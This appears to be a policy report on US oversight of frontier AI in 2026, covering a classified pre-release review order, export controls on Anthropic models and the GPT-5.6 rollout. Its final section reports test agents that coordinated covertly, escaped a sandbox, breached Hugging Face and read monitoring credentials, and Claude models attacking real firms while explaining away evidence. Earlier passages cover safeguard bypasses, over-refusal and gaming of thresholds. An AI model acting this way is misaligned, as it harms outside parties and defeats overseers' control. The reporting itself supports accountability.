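The order is also meant to speed up the repair of software flaws, which was the bottleneck in Project Glasswing. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

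*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form" but calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. CAISI had already been doing such tests for some time, but the order added a formal category of dangerous model and put an intelligence agency in charge of it.

### Where the 30 days fall

Under the order, the government's access comes 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". That is 30 days before a restricted release, and possibly long before a general one. Press reports often described it less specifically, as 30 days before release.

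Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the company announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. Had the order applied then, the government's access would have begun 30 days before the announcement, on 8 March, after 12 days of internal use. But Anthropic said on 26 March that a small group of customers was already testing the model. If those customers counted as trusted partners, the 30 days would have begun on or before 24 February, the day staff first got the model. The order does not define "trusted partner", so a developer could move the date by choosing what to call its first outside testers.

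The 30 days would never begin if a company never planned to give anyone outside the company access to a model. The order contains no rule about internal deployment, so a company could use a covered model for a year to write its code and train the model's successor, and nothing in the order would call for it to tell anyone. The NSA could learn of a model much earlier through the provision on models "under development", but only if the developer chose to ask.

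### A halt to public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. As summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the directive came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

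Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA had the expertise to assess national security threats. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

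CAISI still published some findings. In July, it and the UK's AI Security Institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had stopped publishing what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

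Khanna also asked why the unit kept losing its leaders. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as its head in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. By late November the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page on the center lists leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks among its tasks. That wording would leave the classified tests to the NSA and its partners.

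### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework was, and in late June two White House offices asked the company to release the model to a small set of partners first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

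OpenAI complied, giving about 20 companies access on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives a softer account, in which the company "shared" the partners' participation with the government. In the same post, OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

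OpenAI's test results gave some support to both sides. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to build working attacks, while writing only about a third as much text. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety framework. The administration had no finished threshold, so it relied on officials' judgement of the model when it made its request, much as Anthropic had relied on its own judgement when it withheld Mythos Preview.

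CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". The company released the model to everyone two days later, 13 days after the preview began. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" for releases and that companies alone decide when and to whom they release models.

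The official was technically right, but in June the Commerce Department had used an export-control order to force two Anthropic models off the market, so OpenAI had recently seen what the government could do to a company whose release it disliked. OpenAI also accepted conditions it publicly called undesirable. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, later called the emerging system a "de facto licensing regime". The phrase is a fair description of how GPT-5.6 was handled, although a licence would at least have come with written conditions and a decision that OpenAI could challenge.

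The delay was short. If government reviews add about two weeks to a month of previews, they will do little to widen the internal-external gap. They could also narrow the gap in knowledge, because officials learn about a model while the public is still waiting for it. A review lasting months would widen the internal-external gap more, since the company's staff could keep using the model throughout.

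### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

Google followed on 21 July with a much smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of its cheap, fast Flash model trained further to find and repair software flaws. Google said that it had made the model available to the government before release (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), but little else is public about that review. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026), Google's announcement, mentions governments only as future users. Google planned to offer the model solely to governments and trusted partners through CodeMender, its tool for repairing code, which would make the government both a reviewer and a customer.

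The model shows why a threshold for cyber capability is hard to set. When CodeMender could run it up to five times to produce one report, it was competitive with much larger models on CyberGym, a test of known software flaws that Anthropic had also used. A benchmark that ran the model only once would therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with it. In Chrome's JavaScript engine, it found 55 distinct confirmed problems in a fixed number of runs, compared with 47 for the ordinary Flash model and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. Inside Google, it also wrote a fully reliable attack that got past two standard defences.

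A rule based on size or training cost could miss such a model. The order at least uses the right criterion, which is what a model can do. But the NSA would have to decide how many attempts, which tools and how much computing power to allow in testing, and each choice could change whether a model meets the threshold.

### The framework in August

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework had been completed by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, so many people expected the framework to be published. But an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*), "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

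Officials presented the framework to invited companies the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller firms attended. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House had been pressing Meta to submit its models for review. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that uninvited companies and allied governments received no official information, and that those governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners.

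Much of what outsiders know comes from reports based on people who were briefed on the meeting. The most important of these reports is a second Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting.

| | Order of 2 June (published) | Framework of August (from leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any above a classified level of cyber capability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clear definitions of either |
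| Who judges | The NSA director designates covered models | Officials from several offices carry out the review |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days, with models as close to public release as possible |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Security | Left to the framework | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |

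The preference for nearly finished models pushes the review towards the end of the period of internal use. If a company uses a model internally for two and a half months before release, roughly the lead Buck estimated, its staff will have had the model for about a month and a half when a 30-day review begins.

The limits on employees are the only reported part of the framework that might affect internal use. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes them to mean that a company's own staff would lose some access to the model while the government examined it, but they could apply only to the copy under review. If Nolan is right, the framework would slow internal use for a month. The company could then resume normal use, or it could avoid the limits entirely by not submitting the model.

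The exclusion of open-weight models is odd, because review before release is most useful for them. If a danger appears later, a company can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. Part of the explanation is that a voluntary scheme gives officials no leverage over foreign developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese model families in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That does not explain why the framework leaves out American open-weight developers, who could take part if officials let them.

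The testing system was not ready to run when officials declared the framework complete. In mid-August the White House was still working on testing standards and the roles of several agencies, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials had told companies they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework, which was still private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

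### Should the rules be secret?

The White House has not publicly explained why it is keeping the threshold secret, but there is a serious case for doing so. A published test would show foreign governments which hacking skills American officials fear most, and so which ones to build into their own models. The test tasks might also contain working attacks or flaws that nobody has fixed. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who opposes the secrecy, concedes in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) that officials should withhold information an attacker could use.

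Developers could exploit a public test too. To avoid a review, a company could train its model to score just below the threshold while keeping most of its hacking ability. A company could also spoil the test by accident if the questions and answers ended up in its training data. Google guarded against this by testing 3.5 Flash Cyber on Chrome flaws it had never disclosed.

These are strong reasons to classify the test tasks, and decent ones to classify the exact threshold. The argument about gaming is weaker, however, because the order allows the NSA to share its assessments with developers, who are best placed to game them. Neither argument applies to most of the framework. A foreign spy would probably gain little from knowing that a review lasts 30 days, which offices take part or what "state-of-the-art" means. Londoño would publish such definitions and criteria and restrict only the dangerous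 details.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" cannot govern a technology this important, according to Forlini. Officials can enforce secret rules if they are binding, and journalists and rivals can at least notice when a company ignores voluntary rules that are public, such as company safety frameworks before SB 53. Because the August framework is both secret and voluntary, outsiders would have no way to know if a developer quietly declined to submit a model, or submitted it and ignored the findings.

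Outsiders also cannot judge whether the tests are any good. Aya Ibrahim, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, said that the public could not scrutinise the benchmarks or see who was shaping the framework. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* adds that decisions made inside an intelligence agency are hard to contest. Lori Trahan, a congresswoman who co-sponsors a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership, wants to move the work to an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

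Londoño goes further and argues that a framework this opaque is worse than none, because the purpose of testing is to make the public trust AI models. But the order's main purpose is to protect computer systems. A secret review can do that if it gives agencies and utilities a few weeks to prepare for a new kind of attack, even if the public doesn't trust the result. His criticism is stronger on accountability. People may suspect that a model passed because the company had friends in the White House, or failed because it had enemies there, and without published criteria neither the company nor the government can prove them wrong.

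Smaller developers complain that a company outside the briefing can't tell whether its next model will be covered, so it can't plan a release around the review. According to Nolan, open-weight developers also worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Exclusion might also help these developers, since they avoid the delay and paperwork. Which effect is larger depends on whether buyers come to treat a review as a sign of quality, and the companies that took part have a strong incentive to encourage that.

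## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a government licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models. Claude Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was open only to selected partners. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Ten days before Commerce acted, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes Commerce's action as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them.

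### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was already in court against another department, the Pentagon. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had sought to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American business had received before. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the designation barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work. The administration also told all federal agencies to stop using them.

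The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different statutes, so the company had to sue twice, according to its court brief (Anthropic, 2026). In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March. She found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In Washington, an appeals court declined on 8 April to pause the other designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). The Pentagon lost again in late August, when a judge blocked its blacklist, but the Washington case was still open (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic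 blacklist* (2026)).

Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut the firm off quickly when asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary of a Washington Post report, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

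### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had told officials about the date several times and they had not objected. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) cites another source close to the company who said the government had helped test the model and had approved its release.

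Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he brought the matter up during a call about something else. A source quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) says Amazon was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

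The two sides give different accounts of what happened on Friday. Officials say they tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, with one describing "begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in three calls that the weakness was narrow, but officials had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof".

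Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., about a day after Jassy's warning. By 10 p.m. both models were offline.

| Dates | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Everyone | Selected partners | No licence needed |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Licence needed for both models |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations | Exempt for Mythos 5 only |
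| From 1 July | Everyone, with stricter safeguards | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow | No licence needed |

### A licence requirement by private letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing rules about particular items, buyers and countries. But it can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation.

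BIS has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. It keeps the letters private, and they often come before broader public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Privacy makes sense when a letter names a suspected buyer, who could look for another supplier if warned. Keeping this letter private achieved little, because the shutdown revealed the order the same evening, and Reuters and Bloomberg had copies of the letter within four days.

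The letter also relied on the idea of a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to Canada, unless the engineer is a US permanent resident. Lutnick required a licence for access by any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, with criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

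Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. Lutnick asserted that risk but gave no supporting facts. He also applied the requirement to every country, including close allies.

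### Is using a model an export?

The letter's legality depends on what exactly Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possibilities.

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, since they are the technology itself, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. It applies less clearly to the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that helped someone build software for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter restricted whole models without specifying which controlled items their answers would help to produce.

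The last possible argument, and the government's weakest, is that merely using a model over the internet counts as an export. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS the power to control remote access, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked it.

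Commerce could reply that access lets foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has often warned. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, answers this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. With much effort, engineers can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version.

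The procedure is also open to challenge. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the act's steps for identifying an emerging technology, which include public notice and consultation with other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not require one. The letters may not require a review in general, but that doesn't explain how Commerce could use the emerging-technology power without following the act's steps.

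No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", but Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. The order seems easiest to defend as applied to foreign employees who handle the weights, and hardest as applied to customers, who were the government's main concern.

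### How serious was the weakness?

According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the bypass had made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without any bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no company could meet a standard under which any narrow bypass justified a recall.

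In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, the company acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had omitted this. All eight other models the company tested on that flaw could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could produce it and also find the other flaws in Amazon's report. If the report showed everything the bypass could do, Chinese companies already offered every capability that the order kept from Chinese intelligence.

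Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and Amazon's report is not public. But Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions within two days, and the number of signatories later passed 120, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

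The comparisons measure only what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in the first days after its launch. Someone who extended the technique might have got much more from the Mythos-class model behind the safeguards, and nobody could rule that out in a day. That possibility gave officials a better argument than the report itself did. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the safeguards to block many harmless requests, so that a small breach would reach only harmless material. That is a good design, but officials had to take Anthropic's word that this breach was small.

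The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic's partners already had that version without cyber safeguards, so they had none to bypass. Concern about particular partners, such as the Korean telecommunications firm, explains that part of the order better. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports another reason from an official, who told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

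### The fix and the promises

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend. Talks stalled on 16 June, then resumed. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable 5 offline.

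Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. After Fable 5 returned, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement included the old ones, Commerce's testers rated highly the same safeguards that Commerce had treated as a threat to national security. Strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but testing the old ones before the order would have helped officials judge how serious the weakness was.

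Anthropic also made four promises:

- to give officials early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release;
- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

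It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must add, and how easily others could learn the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparisons are right. With such a scale, both sides could have discussed the severity of the finding on 12 June, as well as whether to trust each other.

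Lutnick's letter of 30 June said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. It listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Little more than a week later, a White House official denied that companies needed anyone's permission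 to release a model.

### Anthropic's own use of the models

Within Anthropic, the order applied only to foreign employees, who needed a licence wherever they worked. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born staff relied on its models. The requirement lasted two weeks for Mythos 5. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem and, in the long run, make it harder for American companies to hire foreign talent.

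Anthropic staff who were American citizens or permanent residents needed no licence, and the order did not stop them from using either model to write code or build a successor. Anthropic wrote that it had removed access for "all users" but did not say whether that included its own engineers. If they kept using the models, the order widened the internal-external gap by 18 days.

Export law could still affect a model a company never released. Foreign researchers who handle a secret model's weights probably receive controlled technology in the legal sense, so a letter like Lutnick's could require a licence for each of them. But the company could continue the work with its American staff, and BIS could send the letter only if it knew the model existed. Anthropic's promise of early access wouldn't necessarily help, because it applies before "broad release" and sets no deadline for a model that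 stays in-house.

### Did the government single out Anthropic?

Commerce sent no similar letter to OpenAI, though Anthropic had found that GPT-5.5 could do everything described in Amazon's report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever". Less than three months earlier, Judge Lin had found evidence that the Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic.

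According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and said the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to cooperate. An official told Axios that other companies' models fell short of Mythos's level, and that any model reaching it would have to go through the administration. Consistent with that, officials went to OpenAI two weeks later, before GPT-5.6 launched, and asked it to restrict the model. Anthropic, by contrast, had already launched and, by Sacks's account, refused to withdraw.

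The warning also came from an investor with billions of dollars to lose, which makes a plot against Anthropic less likely. The order looks more like a hurried reaction to a model that already alarmed officials than a punishment for the earlier quarrel. But the quarrel probably made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's explanation, and Commerce published no test that would let anyone check whether it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

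### The case for keeping such a power

The best thing about the order was its speed. Commerce acted within about a day of the warning, and Anthropic complied within five hours. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the case for suspending access first and settling the technical questions later. A needless suspension does less lasting harm than a late one, because customers get the model back, while an attacker who has already used it to find a flaw still knows the flaw.

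A voluntary system may also need the threat of restrictions to work. At a hearing in July, Kessler was asked why the next company would come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

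The order had none of those qualities, and its critics have evidence that this did harm. Organisations that defended critical infrastructure lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that taking America's best models from all foreign users so abruptly undermined the government's own programme to export American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and argued that it weakened AI safety and governance worldwide. Companies may also hesitate to report a weakness in a partner's model if doing so can get the model pulled from the market by the next evening.

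Kessler insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government made its own assessment of the risks, but it had only about a day to do so. An emergency power could account for such a short assessment by expiring after a week or two unless officials published their reasons and a court or an independent panel agreed. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", and the order ended when he was satisfied.

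Using this power only against released models also gives companies a reason to hold models back. Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models three days after a launch that the company had discussed with the government in advance. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 for its own research, it would have had no foreign customers to cut off and no product to recall.

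## Unreleased models in late 2026: incidents, a shelved release and staff dissent

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had done this while being tested. A research model that OpenAI had never planned to release did most of the damage. Between then and late November the public learned about several more unreleased models through company reports, news leaks, unhappy employees and a famous mathematical proof.

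### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had made generally available on 9 July. Another, which the company later called Internal Model 1, was about the same size, and only OpenAI's own researchers could use it. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without the safeguards that its customers' models have, in an environment meant to keep the tested models off the internet.

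The agents, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to leave messages for each other. They then reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

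None of this improved the agents' scores. Most already had the right answer, but some had read online that the grader also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version had no such check. A few agents refused to take part and wrote that the hacking was unethical. One hesitated, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to tasks that its models could not do. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about

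(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that could not succeed honestly rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more risks some of them took.

Training may have encouraged this. In one training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden answers, and some earned a reward for it. Stix and colleagues had described much the same process in their loss-of-control scenario.

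METR had argued in January 2025 that a model can hurt outsiders before its release, and the Hugging Face incident is a clear example. But METR mainly recommended testing models earlier, and in this case the harm came from a test. Since testers remove safeguards, an internal model under test can be more dangerous than the same model after release. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the largest drop by a factor of more than 100.

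### Eight weeks of missed signs

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff did not know what the team had seen in May and rebuilt the service, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

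They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The company already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. It later found that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI (2026) first described the model publicly on 21 July as "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which sounded like a coming product. A week later, OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype "never intended for public release" and that the company had deactivated and encrypted it. The full report came on 26 August, three months after staff saw the first signs.

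OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused training new models for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and the European Commission also began asking questions.

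Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a different lesson, that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on openness, and publicity about Internal Model 1 would not by itself have stopped the model. OpenAI's employees had the crucial information in May, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Poor internal communication was therefore more to blame than secrecy towards the public.

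### Anthropic searches its records

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own tests. It checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic published these findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

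Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break out. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, had left them connected. The three incidents involved different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
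- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.
- An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic first judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. It was somewhat reassured that the internal model, its most recent, was the only one to stop by itself.

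By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind, after rerunning the models from various points in the original records. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the targets were real, it acknowledged that it might do harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's good behaviour may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic now described the problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that should make it stop. The company found no attempt to hide anything and no goals beyond the assigned task.

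The company's tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this serious, and nobody had thought to test the circumstances in which it occurred. Those circumstances were rare, and the behaviour appeared in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But in a simulation that reproduced them, with mixed signals about what was real and no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

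Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

| Models | Were they public? | First break-in | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Internal Model 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Hugging Face) | Only GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 July | 21 July, after 10 days |
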